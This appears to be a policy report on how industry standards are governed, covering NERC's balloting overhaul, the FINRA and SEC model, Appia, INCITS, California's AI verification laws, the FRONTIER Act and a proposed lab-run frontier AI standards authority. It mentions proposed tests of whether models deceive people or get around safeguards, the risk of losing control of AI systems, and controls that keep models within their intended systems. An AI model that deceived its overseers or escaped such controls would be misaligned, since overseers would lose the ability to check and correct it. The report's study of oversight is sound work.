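If NERC's members refuse to pass a standard that FERC has ordered, Section 321 of NERC's rules gives the board a special procedure for completing it. The board first used this power in 2024, more than a decade after it was created, and used it twice that year. One standard required wind, solar and battery plants to stay connected during grid disturbances, and the other required generators to prepare for extreme cold. FERC had ordered work on both subjects, but members had not given either standard enough support in ordinary ballots.

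Such a power has a good case behind it, because FERC cannot write a standard itself. Without a bypass, the companies that a rule would bind could vote it down indefinitely. The objection is that members may reject a draft because it is bad. According to NERC's draft plan, 82 per cent of first ballots in 2026 were unsuccessful, close to the historical rate of 84 per cent. The failure rate for third ballots has changed more, rising from a historical 46 per cent to 59 per cent. NERC's staff attribute this partly to the number of urgent projects competing for people's attention.

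The board had already gained another power over the agenda in 2023, when Section 322 let it order work on urgent standards without waiting for FERC or the members to ask. NERC (2022) published the staff proposal that became this section. NERC also dropped its own requirement to keep its accreditation from the American National Standards Institute, whose criteria include balance between interests, although it kept most of the voting system based on those criteria. The members do vote on their own procedures. RTO Insider's *NERC’s Standards Process Changes Pass on Second Ballot* reports that one set of changes to NERC's standards manual passed by 183 votes to 7 after an earlier attempt had failed.

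FERC approved the 2023 changes that November, and NERC later had to report on how they were working. Its staff found only modest time savings.

### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 NERC's board gave a new task force a year to redesign the whole process. The task force reported in July 2025 that some companies cast conflicting votes in different segments and that some people voted against drafts they had not read. A company can vote in every segment it qualifies for, so one that owns lines and power plants, supplies customers and trades electricity has four votes. Several members complained that this could let large utilities dominate. APPA (2025), the association of publicly owned utilities, asked for data showing that multiple votes had skewed any results.

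One option was to replace the open pools with a standing ballot body of 22 people, two for each of 11 sectors. A company would have to choose a single sector, and its representatives would have to consult the sector's members and publish their reasons for each vote. For standards that FERC or the board had ordered, the ballot would be only advisory. Large and small electricity users would share a sector. The task force had not decided whether all sectors would have equal weight. If they did, users would have about 9 per cent of the vote, even if few of them had time to read the drafts.

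By December 2025 the plan had changed. APPA and TAPS (2025) objected that it would combine nearly all of the industry into three segments: transmission owners, generators, and a shared segment for suppliers and transmission-dependent utilities. TAPS represents utilities of this last kind, which depend on other companies' lines. The two groups argued that the law requires a balance of interests and that several hundred utilities would no longer be represented separately.

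In the substation ballot, these utilities' 11 votes had a full segment's weight, or 16 per cent of the total. If the utilities had shared a segment with the 59 suppliers, their votes would have had about 3 per cent of the total, and the suppliers could have outvoted them within that segment even if all the utilities agreed.

NERC's trustees accepted the task force's final recommendations in February 2026 (RTO Insider, *NERC Board Accepts MSPPTF Recommendations*, 2026). Mitchell's *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (2026) lists twice-yearly decisions on which projects to start, pools of experts to help draft standards, simpler ballots and faster routes for urgent standards. Curry's *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* describes a ballot body of about 24 members with fewer segments. Its votes would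 confirm a consensus reached earlier rather than test whether one exists.

NERC's committees gain the most from this design. A new Reliability Standards Body will have the final say on which projects go ahead. Anyone can still submit a request, but it will be harder for objectors to stop a project through late ballots than it was under the old system. In its August comments, APPA (2025) said stakeholders should elect the members of any new committee. Companies that must obey many standards could benefit from fewer drafts and rounds of voting, but individual voters lose influence, particularly in groups that no longer have their own segment.

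Western US states and Canadian provinces advise FERC and NERC through a regional body, WIRAB. WIRAB (2026) supported the overhaul but wanted NERC to use the fast routes sparingly. It warned that short timetables are hardest on regions with unusual grids, and that speed does not in itself improve reliability. Most other members called the recommendations a good start that needed more work to make the process fair, according to RTO Insider's *Stakeholders Urge Further Refinement of Standard Modernization Proposals*.

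Before these changes can take effect, NERC has to rewrite its Rules of Procedure and the manual that governs ballots. Comments are due by 26 October 2026, with a ballot in the last ten days of the comment period, according to Texas RE (2026), NERC's regional body for most of Texas. After the trustees adopt the text, FERC must approve it. NERC expects the new system to be fully in place in the second half of 2027.

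### A deadline for data centres

While NERC was redesigning the process, it also had to use the old one in a hurry. Large data centres can change their demand for electricity almost instantly, and NERC had linked them to grid disturbances in Virginia and Texas. It had a plan to deal with the problem, but the schedule was voluntary.

On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file, by the end of the year, one or more standards for "computational loads", which include AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines. It also ordered NERC to change its registration rules so that the owners of these loads would be directly accountable to NERC, and to produce a plan for further standards by March 2027. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) quotes FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, as saying that NERC's schedule "is not optional". National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability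 Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026) notes that FERC wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable offered.

The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October. They would apply to sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

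An agency that cannot write a standard can therefore still decide what the body works on and when it must finish. The old balloting system also met a tight deadline without the bypass, which somewhat weakens the argument for replacing it. But data centre owners are new to NERC, and utilities had a reason to support rules that place duties on someone else. A draft that imposes costs on utilities may be harder to pass.

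### Consent to changes in structure

ICANN has no equivalent of the SEC or FERC, so its board could suspend its accountability reviews without any agency's consent. If FINRA or NERC wanted to remove a duty from its rules, it would have to file the change with its agency and explain it. Anyone could object, including someone with no vote in the body. If the agency found the argument persuasive, the objector would not need support from others, as ICANN's At-Large Advisory Committee does. An objector harmed by the change could then challenge the agency's decision in court.

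The SEC reviews even minor changes to FINRA's structure. In March 2009 FINRA proposed changes to the board of its regulatory subsidiary to match the by-laws adopted for the merger. It could not make them until the SEC issued its *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Relating to the FINRA Regulation Board Composition* (2009). The changes took effect that August, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-39* (2009).

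Unusually, FERC has more power over NERC's structure than over its standards. It cannot draft technical standards, but the law lets it propose changes to the rules that govern NERC itself, and approve or reject changes that NERC proposes. If a voting system gave one interest too much power, FERC could propose a reform without waiting for that interest to agree.

However, agency approval covers only what the written rules fix. FINRA's by-laws let the board decide how many public governors to have, provided that they outnumber the industry governors and the total stays within the limits. The board could therefore go from 13 public governors to 11, and lose its public majority, without changing the by-laws, which would require SEC approval.

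### Whether the agencies defer

Critics of self-regulation complain that agencies approve almost anything the industry body sends them. The law encourages some deference. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. The SEC cannot reject a FINRA rule just because it would have preferred a different one, and since 2010 a proposal counts as approved if the SEC misses its final deadline.

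The SEC's record on FINRA's structure gives the critics some support. The SEC approved the 2007 voting rules that small firms opposed. It approved the change to the subsidiary's board 55 days after filing, and a FINRA proposal the year before had drawn only one public comment. These may well have been sensible changes that few people cared about, so quick approval proves little. The pricing scandal is stronger evidence. The SEC had supervised NASD for decades, yet the problem only came to light when two economists examined public price data.

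Familiarity may also be a factor. Two of FINRA's current public governors are former directors of the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets, which handles rule filings from SROs. Their knowledge of what the SEC expects is useful to FINRA, but SEC staff who review its proposals may find it harder to doubt a board that includes their former chiefs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which discusses FINRA as a template for AI, uses "composition drift" for the related worry that public members' conflicts of interest can shift a board away from public priorities.

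FERC has been more demanding. When it approved the standards for wind, solar and battery plants in July 2025, it added two directives that could require revisions. By July 2026 it had 14 directives outstanding, and NERC was addressing 13 of them through new or revised standards. In these cases FERC was pressing NERC to do more or act sooner, not protecting a minority of members from a change in the voting rules.

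The Federal Power Act requires NERC's procedures to provide for openness, due process and a balance of interests, and the publicly owned utilities have already complained about the overhaul in those terms. FERC will have to decide whether a system with far fewer segments is still balanced, although it has its own reason to want standards faster.

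## Appia, INCITS and California's verification law: who is writing AI assessment rules now

FINRA and NERC cannot change their rules without a federal agency's approval. The organisations now writing rules for assessing AI vary widely in how much government oversight they have. The Appia Foundation, a group of companies, drafts assessment criteria that no agency has to approve. INCITS, a US standards committee, is drafting a risk framework for frontier AI under ANSI's accreditation system. California has passed two laws that put a state agency in charge of recognising private assessors, and a bill in Congress would give a federal agency similar but stronger powers.

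### Appia's members and specifications

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, launched Appia on 17 June 2026. Its announcement lists 13 initial members (Linux Foundation, 2026), and an FAQ from the Appia Foundation groups them by role.

| Role | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies that put AI to use | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens |
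| Providers of models, platforms and computing | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Firms that test, assess and certify AI | Naaia, Nemko |
| Insurers | Armilla AI |

All 13 members are companies, so Appia is not a multistakeholder body by Mueller and Yoo's definition. Its members have different interests, though, and some have some reason to resist tests that are too easy. A manufacturer that buys a model wants to know its faults, and an insurer loses money if it underestimates them. Armilla's chief executive said that shared criteria would let underwriters price AI risk.

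They have less reason to worry about harm to people who aren't customers. Craig Shank, Appia's executive director, said at the launch that AI systems make decisions about people's loans, jobs and children's schools, and that those people deserve to know that the criteria hold up to scrutiny. None of the initial members represents these people. Appia plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society.

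Appia's specifications build on existing standards, especially those of ISO and IEC, and have two layers. Requirements and Guidance covers what a company has to do, and Assessment Enablement covers how an assessor evaluates it. For example, if a standard requires companies to keep a person in charge of AI used in hiring, the first layer might specify what the maker of a hiring tool must build so that a person can overrule it, and the second which records an assessor should examine and what to test.

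When Appia launched, it had a white paper but was still drafting the specifications. These will be free to read and use, although some will refer to standards that other bodies sell. In its FAQ, Appia urges companies to join early because they can still influence the criteria.

### Passing evidence down the supply chain

Appia's specifications are modular, so each company provides evidence only for its own part of a system. If the developer of a model shows that it meets the relevant modules, the companies that build on the model can rely on that evidence instead of repeating the work. Appia calls this "evidence pass-through". The maker of a hiring tool would still be responsible for the tool, and an employer for how it uses the tool.

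This could save a great deal of duplicated testing. It could also improve the evidence, because a small software firm seldom has the access or skill to test someone else's model thoroughly. But a mistake in the developer's assessment would carry over to the products built on the model. If a thousand products rely on one assessment, its criteria matter far more than those for any single product. Model developers are helping to write these criteria, which they will also have to meet.

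Evidence about a model can also stop applying when someone changes how the model works. A model that is harmless as a chat assistant may be dangerous once a company connects it to other software. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what reports on frontier models increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods and resources that testers used to bring out its abilities, and the checks on the results. With those details, a buyer could judge whether the evidence applies to its own product. As a founding member of Appia, OpenAI is well placed to propose making these disclosures a requirement.

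### Who can object to Appia's criteria

Appia has three levels of membership: steering, general and contributor. General members help set the direction of all the work, while contributors take part in particular workstreams. Members write the specifications in working groups closed to non-members. The Steering Committee will decide whether Appia develops its own certification schemes.

The FAQ does not mention fees, voting thresholds or a right of appeal. Appia's host is the Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, and its *Project Charter* for a different project gives some idea of how it usually works. Under that charter, the foundation only confirms that the project follows the foundation's corporate purpose and policies, such as those on nonprofit status, and the project's steering committee must approve new parties. If Appia's charter is similar, its Steering Committee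 controls who joins, and the host would not overrule a weak specification.

Outsiders can send Appia comments through a form on its website, whereas W3C has to consider formal objections from anyone. Appia's advisory board may get outsiders' views more consideration if the members have to respond to its advice.

Appia claims no regulatory authority and says that meeting its specifications is "a technical result, not a legal status". This is accurate but understates what the specifications could do. The Linux Foundation noted in its own announcement that companies already ask for evidence of trustworthy AI in contracts and when choosing suppliers. A supplier that lost business because of Appia's criteria could try an antitrust claim, as NSS Labs did against the security-testing body AMTSO. A person wrongly refused a loan by an assessed system would have a complaint against the lender but hardly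 any way to challenge the criteria.

### The INCITS framework for frontier AI

A day before Appia's launch, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to join a new INCITS project. The project aims to produce a framework for managing risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, including their possible use in creating cyber or biological threats. It covers the whole risk management process and will proceed by consensus.

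Industry is prominent in the project. Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI, runs a company called CertientAI. The announcement quotes him and Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation that OpenAI helped found. ANSI chose Meserole to moderate a session on the subject at its July conference, with speakers from Microsoft, the US standards agency NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

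An interested outsider still has a better way into INCITS than into Appia, partly because ANSI accredits INCITS. Under ANSI's historical criteria for balance, no single interest group may hold more than a third of the places on a body that sets safety standards, or a majority on one that sets other standards. Companies that use AI hold 6 of the 13 places among Appia's founders, or 46 per cent, so if the founders voted as one body, they would fail the limit for safety standards but meet the limit for others.

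Which limit applies to the INCITS project matters a great deal. In its call for participants, INCITS does not say how it will classify the framework, define the interests or decide who votes. Because the framework is meant to deal with threats to public safety, it seems a clear case for the stricter limit.

No agency has to approve an INCITS standard before publication. US agencies may still have a reason to adopt it, because of the preference for voluntary consensus standards in OMB's Circular A-119. The appeals the circular calls for cover only procedure, so they would not help someone who thought the framework too weak. Accreditation is also a private arrangement that a standards body can give up. NERC, for example, dropped its own accreditation requirement when it wanted to work faster.

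### Two Californian laws

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and AB 1405 became law the same day. SB 813 creates a special status for assessors with proven expertise, and AB 1405 requires ordinary AI auditors to register. The state's Government Operations Agency runs both schemes.

Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency can designate an auditor as an "independent verification organization". The agency must publish the application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the company it assesses.

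A verifier may accept payment from that company at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The verifier must not depend on the company for its operations or management. These rules prevent the most blatant abuses, but a developer can still reward leniency less openly, by replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one next time.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and other conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's integrity or competence.

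AB 1405 covers more firms but requires less of them. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out AI audits for compliance with state law must first register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors register by supplying information about themselves and their methods, and the state does not vouch for them. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who held a responsible job in the area under examination at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

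An earlier draft of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bans individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor can therefore give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Critics of FINRA worry about movement in the other direction, because some of its public governors came from the industry.

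Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor after giving notice and a chance to contest the decision or fix the problem. Licensed accountants instead follow their profession's own rules on independence, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

Neither law gives the public much to read about particular models. A registered auditor gives its report to the company that hired it. The report must describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, but outsiders never see it. Verifiers send the agency and the Legislature an annual account of their methods and funding, but the account need not include their findings.

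### What happened to the multistakeholder regulators

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists should keep patient records. Legislators then replaced its contents with a plan for private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" that would certify AI models. The plan later shrank considerably. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's versions, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyzes the June 2026 draft.

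| Version | Who designates the private bodies | What those bodies do | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI drafts | The attorney general, for renewable terms of three years | Certify AI models and applications, and withdraw certification | Certification is at first a defence, and in a later draft creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a new commission | Assess whether systems go well beyond the legal minimum | Failing a standard does not in itself create liability |
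| Enacted | The Government Operations Agency | Assess risks by methods they propose | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |

Despite the regulators' name, the early drafts did not clearly require them to represent several interests. According to the Legislature's summary, applicants would have been judged mainly on their plans for reducing risk. The legal protection was more important, because many developers would have sought a certificate that helped them defeat lawsuits, and they would have had a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier. Under the enacted law, developers gain less from a lenient verifier, but they also have less reason to hire any verifier, and the law does not require them to.

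The June 2026 draft came closest to creating a multistakeholder body. Its commission would have had seven members:

- one from a larger AI business and one from a smaller one;
- an academic expert on AI safety;
- a representative of civil society and one of workers;
- the president of the state accountancy board;
- the attorney general.

The commission would have written the standards itself, after consulting working groups. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and that established standards bodies draw on thousands of experts. It also complained that the draft did not specify whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure.

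The objection about expertise was fair for a commission that drafts standards, but weaker for one that chooses between specialists' drafts. The Legislature dropped the commission before it was set up, so workers and civil society lost the only seats that the committee's version had promised them. Under the enacted law, the agency consults such groups "as appropriate". Its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety, but need not include anyone from a union or a consumer group. On the Chamber's other point, AB 1405 refers to the normal rule-making procedure, but SB 813 still does not.

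The agency now decides, and the Legislature can change the structure by passing another law. The agency is also subject to the courts, unlike Appia's Steering Committee in its ordinary decisions. These outside controls are firmer than those ICANN has had since 2016, but they apply to a scheme that developers can ignore. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary.

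### How private criteria could become Californian law

SB 813 directs the agency to identify and consider existing technical standards, including those from standards organisations and AI companies. The agency does not have to write its own. AB 1405 goes further by requiring registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist.

If Appia's specifications or the INCITS framework became widely recognised, auditors in California could have a legal duty to follow them. Appia's criteria, which are written in members-only groups, would then bind people who had no part in writing them. The state agency could refuse to treat such criteria as suitable, or adopt further professional standards for auditors' conduct, but it would need enough expertise to see what was wrong with the criteria.

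Large developers can take part at each stage. OpenAI belongs to Appia, helped found the forum whose director is promoting the INCITS project, and participates in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, whose standards Appia builds on. Engineers from AI companies will also sit in California's working groups. A consumer group would need the Steering Committee's approval to join Appia and would have to pay for membership. It would also need someone to follow the INCITS project, the ISO and IEC committee, and California's working groups. Civil society groups have the same difficulty in Europe's JTC 21.

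### Federal verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, contains a stronger version of the same idea. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to committee on 23 July 2026 and was still pending there in September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require verification for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. One co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, says in an announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office that this covers only a handful of companies. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

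Applicants for a federal licence would have to show that they are independent of the whole AI industry. California requires independence only from the company being assessed, so a firm that earns most of its income from one developer might be able to verify a rival there but would struggle to get a federal licence. A federal verifier would also have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first.

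If a verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend work on the model. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

The under secretary would have to revoke a licence if, among other things, the verifier lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In the last case, a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to act, which gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. The bill also protects verifiers from claims over catastrophes unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Few firms would take on the work if one disaster could bankrupt them,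 but the protection leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, supports the bill because it would create a competitive market of verifiers who can improve their methods, instead of fixing one method in law. But competition could also reward leniency, since developers choose which verifier to hire. Catastrophes are rare, so years might pass before anyone could tell a lenient verifier from a good one. The bill partly anticipates this problem by having Congress's audit office report every year on whether the verifiers were independent and numerous enough. The verifiers would have no say over this review, unlike ICANN's board, which could postpone reviews of its own organisation.

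### Tests for dangerous capabilities, or procedures for managing risk

A management standard might require a developer to appoint someone responsible for biological risks, test for them and keep records. A test standard would specify which tasks to give the model, what help to give it and which results count as dangerous. A developer can fully comply with a management standard and still use a test that misses those risks.

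The INCITS project's announced subject is a framework for managing risks over the whole process, though such a framework may well require tests. California's laws regulate the assessors and leave the tests to them. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined an audit as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The final version defines it as a check on the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law.

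Appia could produce either kind, since it promises testing criteria for both models and processes, and OpenAI wants it to turn frontier developers' practices into specifications. But the ISO and IEC standards it builds on include management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would come closest to creating official tests of dangerous capabilities, because the under secretary would have to approve each verifier's benchmarks and methods. Two licensed verifiers could still test for the same danger differently, and their results would be comparable only if the under secretary used the power to set minimum requirements for assessments.

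## The proposed standards authority for frontier AI: from federal oversight to a body run by the labs

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single body to test frontier models, which the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Nine days later, the FRONTIER Act, which would instead license competing verifiers, went to a House committee. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a body like the one Hassabis proposed, but without federal oversight.

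### What Hassabis proposed

A month earlier, the US Commerce Department had put export controls on Anthropic's two most powerful models, and the company had to switch them off. It then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

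In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis based the proposed authority on FINRA, the brokers' regulator whose rules need the SEC's approval. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In the interview he went further, describing a majority-independent board that would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, alongside people from industry and government. He did not say who would appoint the members or what would count as independence. Complaints about FINRA's public governors show that a formal majority of independent members would not settle whether the board was independent in practice.

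Industry would probably provide most of the money. Hassabis thought the body would need a lot of it to hire first-rate researchers and pay for the computing that large-scale testing requires.

The review would work roughly as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. A model that reaches the threshold is "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
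2. The lab shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests what the model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields, and whether it tries to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. After release, the lab and the body work together on any critical vulnerability.

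Models below the threshold would be exempt. Those above it would need review regardless of their country of origin or whether anyone can download them. TechCentral, a South African news site, points out that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a lab that handed over its model three days before launch would still comply. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which asks labs to share models voluntarily with federal evaluators, also has a 30-day period. A May draft proposed 90 days, according to PPC Land, which reports that Trump delayed signing after the industry objected.

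At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the labs. Later it would build "held-out" tests, which the labs would not see in advance. Developers who know the questions can train a model to answer them, and a good score is then weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Hassabis also wanted the body to update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and drop those that had become too easy.

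Sharing would be voluntary until the assessments had proved "effective and robust". After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the assessments were good enough, and the labs would help write them during the voluntary period. A private body could not impose such a requirement without government backing. The Alpine Securities ruling on FINRA suggests that a private body may not be able to shut a company out of a market until the government has reviewed the decision.

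The body's largest power would be to coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs if the situation became serious enough. Hassabis described this power in half a sentence of the essay, gave no criteria for using it, and did not say whether a lab could refuse.

### A statutory agency or an international forum

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already argued for a stronger arrangement in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted rules like the Federal Aviation Administration's. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse.

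The government could then block a release or reverse it. Amodei wanted to confine this power to those four risks and to guard against political favouritism. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, which is close to what the FRONTIER Act provides.

His threshold also differs from Hassabis's. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it trains a model, so with a compute threshold it can tell in advance whether the rules will apply. A benchmark threshold depends on what the model can do, but somebody has to run the benchmark first, and if the developer runs it, the developer has some control over whether its model is covered.

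A legislative framework from Anthropic would require an agency to review at least annually which developers the law covers, with input from industry and civil society. Anthropic also opposes overriding state laws unless Congress enacts a regime at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures.

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation eight days before Amodei's essay. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, OpenAI's evaluator could not block a deployment, but Anthropic's regime would let the government block one. Hassabis's plan starts weaker than either and could end close to Anthropic's, though a private body would decide whether a model passes.

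Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also promoting an international forum, possibly under US leadership. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that he raised the idea at a lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit in France on 17 June. He set it out in the *Financial Times* two weeks later. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would bring together government representatives and independent experts to set standards and analyse risks. Altman cited precedents including aviation safety rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

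Countries and companies that followed the forum's rules would get access to the technology. This would give countries without a frontier lab a real incentive to comply. It would do much less to restrain the labs, which already have the technology, although Altman said the forum could act as a check on them. Inspectors would also find it harder to see what a lab is training in a data centre than to examine an aircraft.

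Brookings urged the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a Brookings fellow who once chaired the US communications regulator, as saying that a process confined to the companies gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something".

### How federal oversight dropped out

Hassabis had briefed the administration and the other labs for months, and he wanted the body running by the end of the year. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed his essay within about a day. Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

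The administration's June order stated that it should not be read as authorising compulsory licensing, as a Hoover Institution paper notes. Officials drafted a further order to create a public-private standards body, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it failed to win enough support within the administration. Li (李), in the Chinese-language account *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, links the failure to public objections from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The two explanations are compatible, and both writers rely on the same report in The Information, a technology news site.

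The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to Li. With congressional elections due in November, a new law was also unlikely to come quickly.

Over the same months, OpenAI's public statements shifted towards acting without waiting for the government. In June Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". He still wanted compulsory federal rules and wrote that industry standards should complement them.

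On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to go ahead without government oversight. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

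| | Hassabis's proposal, July | Reported plan, September |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Federal | None |
| Board | Independent majority | Candidates for chair and chief executive under discussion |
| Testing before release | By the body, with federal agencies | Support for outside testers; its own role undecided |
| Legal force | Voluntary, then a condition of release in the US | Enforcement powers not known |
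| Auditors | Encourages a market of outside auditors | Certifies them |
| Slowdown | Could coordinate one | Not reported |

Without the government, nobody would have the control that the SEC has over FINRA's rules, discipline and structure, so more than the first row of the table would change. A body that copies FINRA's board and funding but has no such agency above it is closer to the Appia Foundation than to FINRA.

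### Whether the authority exists yet

The authority still seems to be a plan. The original report, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, says only that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan adds that her own outlet had not verified the report. OpenAI has confirmed the joint work. Some news aggregators say the authority has already been launched, but no launch announcement had appeared in major news coverage by early December.

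Li gives the fullest account of that plan. The authority would support third-party testing before release, set rules on how labs report safety incidents, and work out how labs should carry out promises they have already made. It would also decide who is qualified to audit the labs. The working group was still debating whether the authority should also run tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models, but some members doubted it had the resources for all the testing frontier models need.

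The group had discussed several well-known people for the senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until the end of June. Krishnan had told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", a reference to the US drug regulator. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Some had not been approached, and some may no longer have been under consideration.

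A well-known chair could help the authority resist pressure from a lab, but that depends largely on who can dismiss the chair. The reports don't describe any voting rules, appeals process or way of appointing directors. They also don't specify whether a lab could withdraw after a bad result.

The authority would decide which models count as frontier models. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. They would then face thresholds their competitors had set. Two days before OpenAI's statement, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them.

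Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on similar problems. A person who had been involved in the Forum's work told The Information that new organisations of this kind may not solve those problems, because companies and policymakers sometimes create an institution to answer public concern.

### The White House accord and its auditors

Meanwhile, the administration reached its own agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. On 29 September the companies signed a four-point plan at the White House that relies on internal controls and independent audits and creates no new body. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the plan as a continuation of self-regulation. The chiefs of Meta and Nvidia had opposed the draft order.

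On 3 December officials met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and set deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which still called the accord "nonbinding". The White House's statement, as given in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, sets out what each company should do:

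| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor whether models stay within the digital systems they are meant to use |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance with the accord |

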